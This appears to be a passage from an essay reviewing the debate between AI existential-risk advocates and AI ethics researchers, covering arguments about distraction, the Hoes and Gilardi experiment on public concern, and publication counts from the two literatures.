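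The four choices clarify some of the arguments of the period. Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was mainly about certainty, while Bostrom's case rested on extremity. Clearer terms would not have settled the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom, though. They argued about dates, but Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the real disagreement was about how important and how tractable the problem was today.

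*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argued that harms from existing AI could make other existential risks worse, even if nobody built a machine with goals of its own. *Bridging the gap* proposed an "incompletely theorized agreement", an idea from law in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, someone worried about biased loans and someone worried about superintelligence might both support independent audits.

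Roytburg and Miller found little overlap between the two literatures, so these proposals do not seem to have brought them together. But this separation does not establish Crawford's charge that one side was taking something away from the other.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of that charge into two steps. Talk of existential risk must increase hype and investment in AI, and the extra investment must then draw effort away from present harms. Either step could fail, since ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the worry, and a company with more money could spend some of it on reducing bias. The paper accepts that technology executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could well distract from present harms, but questions whether talk of existential risk gave them their prominence.

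*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports experimental evidence from Hoes and Gilardi that people who read or heard about existential risk became more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about current harms. This makes it less likely that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide between dangers. Gates's interviews also provide evidence against that idea, since some researchers accepted Russell's argument while working on fairness, privacy or robustness.

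The experiment did not, however, cover grant budgets, conference programmes or ministers' time, which are closer to fixed quantities. Roytburg and Miller's figures partly fill that gap. They found 2,874 papers that matched only safety keywords and 2,959 that matched only ethics keywords, and the combined yearly total rose from 510 in 2020 to 938 in 2022. Ethics was evidently not squeezed out of publication. But the collection includes the main ethics conferences, the safety papers include ordinary robustness research, and nobody knows how many more ethics papers there would have been without Bostrom's book.

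The call for proposals that followed Musk's gift included employment, so the alarm about superintelligence brought the subject some attention and money that it might not otherwise have had. This fits poorly with Ng's complaint that publicity about one danger draws attention away from others. However, machine learning researchers still lacked a technical problem to work on in this area.
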